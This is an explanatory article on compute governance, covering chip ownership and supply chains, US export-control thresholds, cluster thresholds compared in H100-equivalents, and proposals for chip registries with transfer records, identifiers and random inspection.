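# Registering compute: chip registries, cloud and on-premise reporting, and limits on buying advanced chips

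## Computing power and why governments might register it

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Companies train and run advanced AI systems on large numbers of specialised processors, which are physical goods with makers, owners and locations. A government can therefore register them, require owners and cloud companies to report how much computing power they hold or rent out, look for abnormal use, and bar some buyers from some kinds of chip. Only some of these measures are law. American export controls, which restrict foreign sales of the most powerful chips, are in force, but much of the rest consists of bills, orders that a later president withdrew, and proposals from researchers.

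### Chips, clusters and two meanings of compute

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model does its task well. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. An advanced chip is a processor built for AI work in data centres and powerful enough to meet a legal threshold. It can do many of these calculations at once. Most advanced chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first developed to draw images on screens and AI researchers adopted around 2010 to 2012. Computing work is measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part.

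No single chip can train a leading model in any useful time. Manufacturers put several chips, commonly eight, into one server, and operators connect thousands of servers with fast cables and switches into a cluster that works as one machine. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips announced by Amazon's cloud division would draw more than 25 megawatts, at 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, before networking, storage and cooling. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet, spread over many sites, drew about 1.9 gigawatts, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the industry's computing power from company disclosures, financial filings and analysts' figures.

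"Compute" can mean either capacity, the rate at which hardware can work in operations per second (FLOP/s), or usage, the total number of operations a job uses. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second and models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster at the capacity threshold, running at full speed, would reach the training threshold in 10^6 seconds, or a little under twelve days. Real clusters would take longer because they fall short of their rated speed.

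A register of chips records computing capacity, but it cannot show how much of that capacity is used or for what. The same cluster might spend three months training one model or answering chatbot queries, which engineers call inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and training combined.

Comparing capacity across different makes of chip requires a common unit. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, uses the H100-equivalent, calculated by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit measures theoretical peak capacity, so two clusters with the same total can perform quite differently. American export law uses a different measure, total processing performance, which also accounts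 for the bit length of the numbers being processed.

### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them, and it has few rivals. According to a ranking on the chart site Voronoi, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the total for the five firms ranked. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and China's Huawei 132,000.

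The Taiwanese company TSMC etches the chip's circuits on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, about sixteen weeks before the chip ships. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the most advanced manufacturing at roughly 90%. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including chips for phones and cars, is lower. *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (TrendForce, 2026) puts it at 72.5% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for the Chinese firm SMIC. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

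The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers. About eight weeks before shipment, TSMC joins the processor and memory on a thin silicon layer, a step called advanced packaging. This is the most useful stage for counting AI chips, because most of the chips packaged this way are AI chips, while most advanced wafers are used for other products. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of advanced packaging in 2025 but only about 12% of the world's advanced wafers, since phones and personal computers compete for the same wafer production lines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts their share of packaging at 80–85% after TSMC expanded its capacity.

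From there the chip passes to a server maker, which mounts it with seven others, and then to a data centre, either directly or through a distributor. More firms handle it at this end of the chain, and resale becomes possible. Ownership is still fairly concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and Epoch AI guesses that 16 million of them were running. The other 29% is therefore several million H100-equivalents, spread among many more owners.

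Owners and users of chips are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and instead rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, more than any other developer. A register that listed only owners would record very little of that computing power under OpenAI's name.

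### Why compute and not data or algorithms

The case for regulating AI through chips rests on the claims that compute matters to AI and that governments can control access to it. Sastry and colleagues support the first claim by pointing out that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months and grown 350-million-fold in thirteen years, and that developers paid for this because more compute reliably produced more capable models. They support the second by arguing that compute is detectable, excludable, quantifiable, and produced by a concentrated supply chain, while the other ingredients of AI lack these properties or have them to a lesser degree.

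A large cluster is hard to hide because it occupies buildings the size of several football fields, needs permits and a large power supply, and can cost billions of dollars. Data and algorithms leave no comparable trace. But an owner could hide a cluster by building it underground or inside some other industrial plant, and satellite images may not distinguish AI clusters from the general-purpose machines in most large data centres.

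Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and capacity that one customer is using is not available to others. Published data and algorithms, by contrast, cost almost nothing to copy, and nobody can recall them. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

Chips can also be counted and their specifications measured, whereas nobody has a good unit for a research team's talent. But counting chips accurately requires access. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the compute Google DeepMind used at the end of 2025 runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If careful outsiders can do no better than that, the case for compulsory reporting is stronger. Concentrated production lets governments make use of the other properties, because a government that can impose rules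 on one foundry and a handful of designers can reach nearly every advanced chip before anyone buys it.

Sastry and colleagues set out their own ratings as follows. They are judgements, not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
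| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Training a leading model takes a huge cluster, but the result is a file, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy runs on perhaps a few dozen chips. Controlling compute therefore affects who can make such a model much more than where it spreads after a leak or an open release. Sastry and colleagues conclude that regulators should act during development. One could equally conclude that a chip register doesn't help with models already in circulation.

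Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. A specialised model can be hazardous even when it is small, which is why the 2023 order set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, so a fixed threshold covers less of the risk each year.

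Developers might also learn to train models across many scattered, unregistered machines. A 2023 article in Asterisk magazine estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take roughly 10,000 MacBook Pros running for a month. The laptops would cost $24 million, compared with $4–12 million for the original training. The article called such a setup infeasible at the time and inefficient at any time, but conceded that people who cannot buy proper chips might accept the inefficiency. That was a reasonable assessment in 2023, but it depends on this kind of training remaining technically inferior.

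### What a register would be for

People who favour a register want it for different reasons, and the reasons call for different records.

A government that registers chips to enforce export controls needs to know whether each chip is still where its licence allows it to be. This requires serial numbers, addresses and records of every resale, but little information about what the chips compute. The records have to cover even small lots and obscure buyers, because smugglers don't need to buy in bulk from one seller.

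A government that wants to know who could train the most capable models needs the total number of chips at each large site, the speed of the connections between them, and above all the names of the tenants, because the leading developers rent their computing power. It can ignore someone who owns fifty chips. Five companies could supply most of the ownership figures. Monitoring hardware would also help competition regulators keep the largest technology companies in check, says Diane Coyle, an economist and co-author of the 2024 study, in the University of Cambridge press release *Artificial intelligence*.

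Sastry and colleagues suggest that if a deployed model is doing serious harm and officials can identify it, regulators could work with the compute provider to shut it down, much as authorities take criminal websites offline through the companies that host them. An annual return would be of little use in an emergency like this, because officials would have to act quickly. They would need a current list of large sites, a contact at each one, and the legal power to order a shutdown.

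A treaty requires records that rival governments will believe, and a government has no reason to trust its rival's own registry. The parties therefore need inspections and a way to prove a fact about a cluster without exposing everything else on it. Sastry and colleagues recall the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created pressure for an American build-up. They argue that openness about compute could prevent a similar error, but that in certain cases it could speed up a race.

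Whatever the registry's aim, a body that held detailed reports on every developer's computing would be, in their words, "a uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage". This is a reason to decide what the registry is for first and collect only the information that purpose requires.

### Four instruments that lean on each other

Four instruments recur in the proposals and laws. A chip registry is an official record of individual advanced chips, their owners, their locations and every transfer. Reporting duties require organisations to declare the computing capacity they own, and require cloud companies to identify their customers and declare large rentals. The duty on cloud companies is called "know your customer" (KYC), a term from banking. Monitoring of use means checking for signs of what a cluster is doing, such as whether it is training a model or serving one. Purchase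 limits forbid sales of certain grades of chip to certain buyers, or require a licence for them.

None of these measures does much alone. The government needs a registry's independent total to check owners' reports against. A registry shows who could train a large model, but the government needs cloud reports and some monitoring to find out who is doing so, and it needs the other records to decide where to monitor. Companies can get around purchase limits by buying resold chips, which a registry might expose, or by renting chips over the internet from a cloud provider that doesn't check who they are. Purchase limits also help enforce the other duties, because a government can refuse further chips to a company that does not report.

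A register that starts late and covers only new chips would miss most existing AI compute at first, but fairly little of it after a few years, because sales are growing so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that chips shipped in the last two years provide a large majority of all AI compute in existence. Growth has not slowed. In November 2026, NVIDIA reported quarterly data centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier.

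### The idea from 2022 to 2024

Researchers noticed early that hardware was the tangible part of AI. The Asterisk article quotes a group from OpenAI who wrote in 2020 that the materials in chips are "countable, trackable, and inspectable". On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. The ban gave the American government a practical reason to care where a chip went after its first sale.

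Proposals for the missing mechanisms followed in 2023. Yonadav Shavit, a doctoral researcher at Harvard, suggested that chips could store occasional snapshots of their work, which an inspector could check against what the developer had declared. Others proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud companies, so that firms barred from buying chips could not rent them instead. The Asterisk article described a combined system for general readers: a registry updated at every change of owner, advance registration of large training runs, customer checks, and export controls to keep chips inside the countries that enforce the rules. Its author, who worked at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, called compute governance "more of a vision than a template".

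BIS revised its export rules on 17 October 2023, and Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October with its reporting duties for large models and clusters. The study by Sastry and colleagues, published the next February, included an international chip registry among a dozen possible measures. Its nineteen authors, from OpenAI, Cambridge and elsewhere, called the ideas exploratory and disagreed about which, if any, were desirable. That April, a group of US senators led by Mitt Romney outlined a scheme in which chip sellers would report to an oversight body and vet their customers. In December 2024 they introduced a bill based on it, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which died when that Congress ended a few weeks later. The executive order's reporting duties lapsed with the order in January 2025, which left export control as the main body of American law on who may have advanced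 chips.

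## Which chips and which clusters would count

A register needs a threshold, because nobody proposes to track the processor in every laptop. Laws and proposals apply the threshold to the chip, the cluster, the building or the training run, and that choice largely determines who measures. A chip's maker publishes its performance, so an official can check a shipment against a data sheet. A cluster's size depends on which chips its operator has connected, and the operator can change that. Permits and bills record a building's power supply, but the power can also be used for ordinary web servers. The size of a training run is closest to what most regulators worry about, but usually only the developer knows it.

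### How American law measures a chip

The most developed chip threshold in force is entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the schedule of goods whose export BIS controls. It grades chips by two numbers. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is counted as two operations on data sheets, so the formula includes a factor of 2. It includes the bit length because a chip typically does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, and a maker could otherwise change the chip's score by quoting a different format. If formats still give different totals, the highest one counts. Makers also often advertise a faster rate for "sparse" data, where the chip skips the zeros, which doesn't count.

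The second number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic silicon with non-planar transistors, the raised structures that all leading chips use, so a maker can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) places a chip in a grade if the chip meets either of that grade's tests.

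| Grade | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the formula's factor of 2 isn't applied again. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the upper limit. Dividing the TPP by the die area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of about 19.

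The GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia launched in 2022, performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of roughly 609 square millimetres. Its TPP is about 5,300 and its density 8.7, so it also falls in the upper grade. The entry excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800. A gaming chip above that figure is controlled, though it may qualify for a licence exception.

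### Clusters on one scale

Cluster thresholds use several different units, and converting them to H100-equivalents shows how far apart they are. The second-to-last column gives the time a cluster exactly at the threshold would need for a training run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that poses systemic risk.

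| Line | What it measures | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | Chips kept together outside monitored sites | 16 | 50 years | Draft treaty, 2025 |
| 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | Computing power that one data centre, or several linked ones, provide to companies from China and certain other countries | 760 | 13 months | In force since 19 November 2026 |
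| 1 megawatt | A building's power supply | 780–920 | 10–12 months | Illustration only |
| 26,900,000 TPP a year | One buyer's imports | 1,700 | 6 months | Never enforced, since rescinded |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | One cluster | 100,000 | 3 days | Revoked January 2025 |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest figure, sixteen H100s, which fill two ordinary servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting development of the most advanced AI.

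12,000,000 is the threshold above which a new American rule requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that serve Chinese companies. The hardware news report *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*, from TechPowerUp, gives the equivalent as roughly 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800, the value for one H100, gives 760.

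The 26,900,000 figure was an annual allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing scheme that BIS issued in January 2025. PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* says the cap applied to each final recipient, no matter how many exporters supplied the chips.

The table includes a megawatt row because a register of buildings would need a threshold of that kind. Sastry and colleagues put an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, so a megawatt can run about 780 H100s, not counting power for cooling. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's whole fleet, which includes newer and more efficient chips, work out to about 920 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

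The 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold in operations per second without specifying a bit length. The threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits, but about 50,000 at 8 bits. An owner with 70,000 H100s could therefore have chosen whether it had to report by choosing the bit length. TPP avoids this ambiguity, which is a good reason to use it for cluster thresholds.

The highest threshold in the table is about 6,000 times the lowest because the proposals have different aims. The order's drafters wanted reports on a few giant machines, while Scher and colleagues want to ensure that no unmonitored group of chips anywhere could carry out a dangerous training run.

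### What fits under a line

At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second (760 × 990 trillion × 0.4). A training run of 10^25 operations would take them about thirteen months, and one of 10^26 would take more than ten years. A company limited to one such cluster would fall well behind the leading developers.

Developers could still do a good deal below the threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model of January 2025, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B. The same 760 chips could do that training in roughly five and six months respectively, or less with 8-bit arithmetic. They could also run models that somebody else had trained. If one copy of a leading model needs a few dozen chips, as Sastry and colleagues estimate, 760 chips could hold about twenty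 copies. A threshold based on training times has little to do with running models.

The draft treaty would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak would need five years to reach the higher limit, which makes a banned run impractical on a cluster too small to be inspected. But they would pass 10^22 in eighteen days, so the owner of such a cluster could carry out a run that legally needed approval, and inspectors would have to learn of it some other way.

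### Chips designed to a limit

Chipmakers can design chips to fall just below a published limit. The first American limits, set in October 2022, applied only to chips that exceeded 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both criteria. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic performance but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second.

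The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the controls the following October, dropping the connection test and adding one for performance density. The new test makes it harder to avoid the controls by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. If a maker divided an H100 into four chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, under the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could connect the four. But each would still have a performance density of 19, which puts it in the upper grade. To avoid the controls altogether, the maker would have to divide the H100 into ten chips, each with a TPP just below 1,600, and the buyer would then have ten chips to connect in place of each H100.

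Nvidia designed chips to fit the new limits too. The H20, its next data-centre chip for China, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9, just inside the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. The RTX 4090 D, a gaming card, had a TPP of about 4,700 and also complied with the rules as written. The limits did have an effect, since the H20 lacked most of the H100's arithmetic performance. But the H20 had faster memory than the H100, and the speed at which a model answers queries depends heavily on how quickly the chip can read its memory. Neither TPP nor density measures this.

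American rules now cover memory in two places. Since December 2024, entry 3A090 has controlled high-bandwidth memory as an item in itself if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has officials consider some exports to China case by case, rather than presuming refusal as before, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the TPP limit to fit that chip.

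More measurements make a limit harder to design around, but each one must also be verified. TPP is based on the highest rate the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. For exports under the January 2026 rule, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, and the applicant must explain any change in the model's specifications since launch. Without such checks, a chip's real performance can differ from its legal grade. In October 2026 TechPowerUp reported that hobbyists had as much as doubled the computing performance of three older generations of GeForce card. Such a modification doesn't change the brochure, so the legal grade stays the same.

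BIS also reverses the burden of proof. A foundry making an advanced chip for an unfamiliar designer has to take the designer's word for what the chip will do. The rules therefore presume that the chip is in the upper grade and meant for data centres, unless the companies involved rebut the presumption by one of a few set routes. Merely asserting that the chip falls just below the line is not enough. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the November rule narrowed those routes, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered.

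### Holdings split among sites and owners

Cluster thresholds have a similar weakness, since an owner can divide a cluster more easily than a chip. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each together have as much computing power as the 2023 order's threshold, yet none of them would have had to report. This matters more if scattered sites can work together well. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that distributed training, which splits one run across several locations, could let sites of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run jointly. A government evading a ban would accept the inefficiency of distributed training, so the size of today's clusters is a poor guide to where to set the threshold under a ban. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

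Rules usually add holdings together. The November 2026 rule counts the 12,000,000 TPP whether it sits in one data centre or across "linked data centers", meaning facilities whose operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It also covers indirect access, such as when a reseller trains models on a Chinese firm's behalf. The AI Diffusion Rule added holdings together by buyer.

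Adding up by connection works when one operator runs all the sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether the rule would combine them, and whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. But a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers and link them over the internet. Together the chips could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in about six weeks if the links didn't slow them down, though in practice they would. The ten sites might well count as linked, but the licence requirement depends on what the parties to a chip shipment know, and each provider may not know that the other nine exist. Adding up by buyer would catch this arrangement if somebody held all ten sets of records and could trace any shell companies to the same owner.

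### Fixed lines in a moving field

Advances in hardware and algorithms both make a fixed threshold outdated, with opposite effects. As chips improve, a threshold on computing power covers more machines. When American officials set the 4,800 TPP limit in 2022, it was just below the performance of the A100, then one of the best chips on sale. The B200 has more than seven times the limit, and high-end gaming cards also exceed it. A cluster of B200s reaches 12,000,000 TPP with fewer than half as many chips as a cluster of H100s.

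Better algorithms also allow developers to reach dangerous abilities with less compute than the threshold. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained at their limit of 10^24 operations when a treaty took effect would be more capable, potentially much more, than one trained at that scale today. For example, if the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a run of 10^24 operations in three years would achieve what takes 8 × 10^24 now. A threshold that nobody revises therefore covers a growing number of unremarkable machines while missing more of the risk. Raising it would exclude some of those machines but miss even more of the risk.

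Governments have revised computer thresholds before. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced one measure of computer speed, in millions of operations per second, with another, in trillions. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on the change in December 2005. BIS has moved much faster with AI chips, changing the limits or adding new ones in 2023, 2024 and twice in 2026.

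Frequent revision creates problems of its own. Chip designers plan years ahead, and an owner who was below the threshold last year may be above it now without having bought anything. Revision can also loosen rules as well as tighten them, as the move from presumed refusal to case-by-case review showed in January 2026. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's parties change the training limits after it took effect, and would restrict research into better algorithms so that the limits lasted longer. The second measure is far more intrusive than anything in a chip register, and it implies that a limit on compute cannot hold for long by itself.

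### Small owners

A lower threshold burdens more people who have nothing to do with advanced AI. Epoch AI's ownership figures can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on how many. At the end of 2025, owners other than the five largest held about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. That total could include at most 58 separate holdings of 100,000, about 7,600 of 760, or about 360,000 of 16. The real numbers must be much lower, because some holdings are far above the threshold and others are below it. Still, a registry with hundreds of thousands of entries would need a much larger agency to run it than one with a few thousand.

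A low threshold would affect universities most. A single well-funded laboratory can afford two servers, and under the draft treaty a laboratory with any more than that would have to move its chips to a monitored site. Gamers would also be affected if the register counted every chip above some level of performance. An RTX 4090 is a third of an H100-equivalent, so a large gaming café with about fifty of them would exceed sixteen H100-equivalents.

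Exemptions can spare these groups, and they are easiest to enforce when they depend on the hardware. Leaving out chips not designed or marketed for data centres exempts most gamers, and capping the exemption at a TPP of 4,800 stops a company from filling a data centre with very powerful gaming cards outside the rules.

An exemption based on use is harder to enforce. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the November 2026 rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. TechPowerUp notes that a system generating text, images, video or code does not qualify. The same chips can do either job, so an operator could switch them from ranking products to training a language model without moving any servers. An official applying the exemption would have to know what the chips were computing as well as how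 many there were.

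## A registry of chips and their owners

A chip registry would work much like a land or vehicle registry, and officials could keep it without knowing what any chip computes. The full registries described here are proposals. The closest rule in force is an American one that requires chip factories to vet and report on some of their customers.

### One chip's record

A full registry would follow each chip from the factory to the scrapyard, and somebody would have to file an entry at every step. Put together, the proposals suggest a record roughly like this:

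| Step | Who files | What the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The chip's designer, or the factory on its behalf | Identifier, model, TPP and performance density, date and place |
| First sale | Designer and buyer | Buyer's name, the people who control the buyer, delivery address, any export licence |
| Each later transfer | Seller and buyer | New owner, date, destination |
| Installation | Owner or data-centre operator | Building, server, declared use |
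| Destruction, loss or theft | Last owner | Date, cause, proof |

The database would be small enough to fit on a phone, since ten million records of a kilobyte each take up ten gigabytes. Almost all the work would be in making sure the entries are accurate.

Chipmakers already give their products serial numbers, but anyone can peel off a label or copy it. A stronger identifier is a secret cryptographic key built into the chip during manufacture. To check the chip, an inspector sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against a matching public key in the registry. A chip with a copied serial number fails the test because it lacks the secret key. A component that holds such a key can cost less than a dollar, while the chip costs $40,000 or more. The component has to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor, or an owner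 could swap it. Sastry and colleagues also mention physically unclonable functions, which derive a fingerprint from tiny accidental differences between chips. They consider how to add an identifier cheaply without harming the chip an open question.

Both the buyer and the seller need to sign for a transfer, because a seller reporting alone could claim to have sold chips that it had kept. OHGOOD, a proposal for an international non-profit register, would have both sides confirm the details, for example within seven days. It would check each company's identity once, when the company opened an account, and require the company to name the people who ultimately control it. Resellers would not have to unpack and power up every chip to prove they held it, because that would be impractical for a firm that only passes boxes on. The first real proof of possession would therefore come at installation,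 when the owner can run the chip and have it sign a message.

The closing entry is easy to abuse, because nobody looks for a chip that its owner has declared destroyed. OHGOOD expects few large write-offs, because owners who upgrade usually sell their old chips (intelligence agencies are an exception). A report that a thousand chips have been destroyed would therefore justify an on-site inspection.

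### Six proposals

In 2023, Timothy Fist and Erich Grunewald, who study chip smuggling, proposed tracking chip transfers. Sastry and colleagues took up the idea in their outline of an international registry. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger, which auditors would use to find diverted chips and decide who was liable.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, examined an American version in 2024. Manufacturers would register their chips with BIS, and companies would then report each transfer. Convergence Analysis thought the manufacturers' part would be simple to enforce, because Nvidia and AMD held over 95% of the market and most other designers kept their chips and rented out access to them. But Google and Amazon, two of the other designers, supplied over 25% of the computing power that the five largest designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025.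 A registry would now have to cover them too, though it would still involve only a handful of firms.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose the most extensive scheme. They want governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs anywhere in the world. Chipmakers and factories would report how many chips they produced and sold, and a separate chain-of-custody database would record each chip's owners, location and declared purpose. Inspectors could compare the two sets of records. The paper also suggests keeping the records on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries are very hard to alter later, even if they are false.

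The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asks for much less. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) recommends that BIS use its existing powers to require a notification whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. The October 2023 export rules set a small precedent by creating a notification requirement for a few high-end gaming chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

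| Proposal | Who would keep the records | What companies would file | Which chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues, after Fist and Grunewald | Unspecified, but international | Every transfer, starting with the producer | New, cutting-edge AI chips |
| Convergence Analysis | BIS | Registration at manufacture, then transfers | High-end AI chips |
| OHGOOD | An international non-profit | Manufacture, transfers, rentals and losses | Chips that could play a significant part in high-risk training |
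| Al Ramiah and colleagues | An international technical body | Production totals, plus each chip's owner, location and purpose | All chips above a performance threshold |
| CNAS | BIS | Exports, re-exports and ownership transfers | Controlled chips sent abroad |

BIS could start on the CNAS version soonest because it needs no new law. That version would cover the chips most likely to be diverted, but it would leave out chips that stay in the United States, so nobody could check the notified total against the number of chips made.

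The penalty for a false entry has to outweigh the gain from making it. OHGOOD suggests penalties ranging from a warning letter for a small firm to criminal charges for a large one that breaks the rules on purpose. It also suggests a deposit of about 5% of the chip's price, which the registry would repay to the current owner in five yearly instalments. On a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000, repaid at $400 a year. A smuggler would treat the loss of $2,000 as a business expense, so the deposit is a weak deterrent. It is more useful for detection, because an unclaimed instalment shows the registrar which chip to look for.

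Existing law allows much heavier fines. CNAS calculates that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of over $200 million, more than BIS's annual budget. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose having customs officers seize undeclared chips and cutting offenders off from firmware updates and future supplies. Losing a supplier may be worse than a fine for a company that depends on buying new chips every year.

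### Counting the missing chips

The simplest test of a registry is to subtract. Take some invented numbers. Factories have made 1,000,000 chips since the registry opened, owners have reported 40,000 as destroyed, and the registry lists 930,000 in use or in stock:

1,000,000 − 40,000 − 930,000 = 30,000 missing chips

Most of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Suppose 12,000 chips went to small buyers whom the registry exempts, and another 8,000 have left the factory but their paperwork is late. That leaves 10,000 chips, or 1% of the total, unexplained. If they were H100s, their combined computing power would be about thirteen times the threshold in the new American rule on foreign data centres. Running together at 40% of peak speed, they could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

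The subtraction works only if the first number comes from a source other than the registry. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that inspectors compare entries with factory output logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies. Secret factories are a smaller worry because advanced chips are so hard to make. Sastry and colleagues argue that it would be difficult to build a factory for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. They also think existing factories are unlikely to under-report, but inspectors could guard against this by putting sensors on the manufacturing equipment or looking for undeclared purchases of materials.

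Counting wafers is too crude for this purpose. If a factory starts 1,250,000 chips and 80% of them work, it produces 1,000,000. An inspector who assumes that 82% work will expect 25,000 more chips than exist, which is more than twice the unexplained gap. Counting finished chips after packaging and testing is better, because the factory then knows how many work.

A registry can count every chip correctly and still have the wrong location for some of them. If a company registers 5,000 chips at a warehouse in one country and ships them to another without updating the registry, the total is still correct. Detecting the move requires either inspecting the warehouse or having the chips report their own location, which has its own problems.

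### How many chips to inspect

Nobody could inspect a million chips, but inspecting a random sample can reveal false entries. If 1% of entries are false, each pick has a 99% chance of being true, so the chance that 300 picks are all true is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. This chance hardly depends on the size of the registry, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million entries as for a hundred thousand.

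As a rule of thumb, the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry is 3 divided by the share of entries that are false. That is about 30 checks if one entry in ten is false, and about 3,000 if one in a thousand is.

Checking a random sample of entries gives a registrar better evidence about widespread fraud than about rare fraud. If 300 checks find nothing wrong, the inspectors can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of entries are false. In a registry of a million chips, that still leaves room for nearly 10,000 chips in the wrong hands. If the inspectors do find a false entry, it tells them about only one chip, its seller and its claimed buyer, and they have to investigate to learn more.

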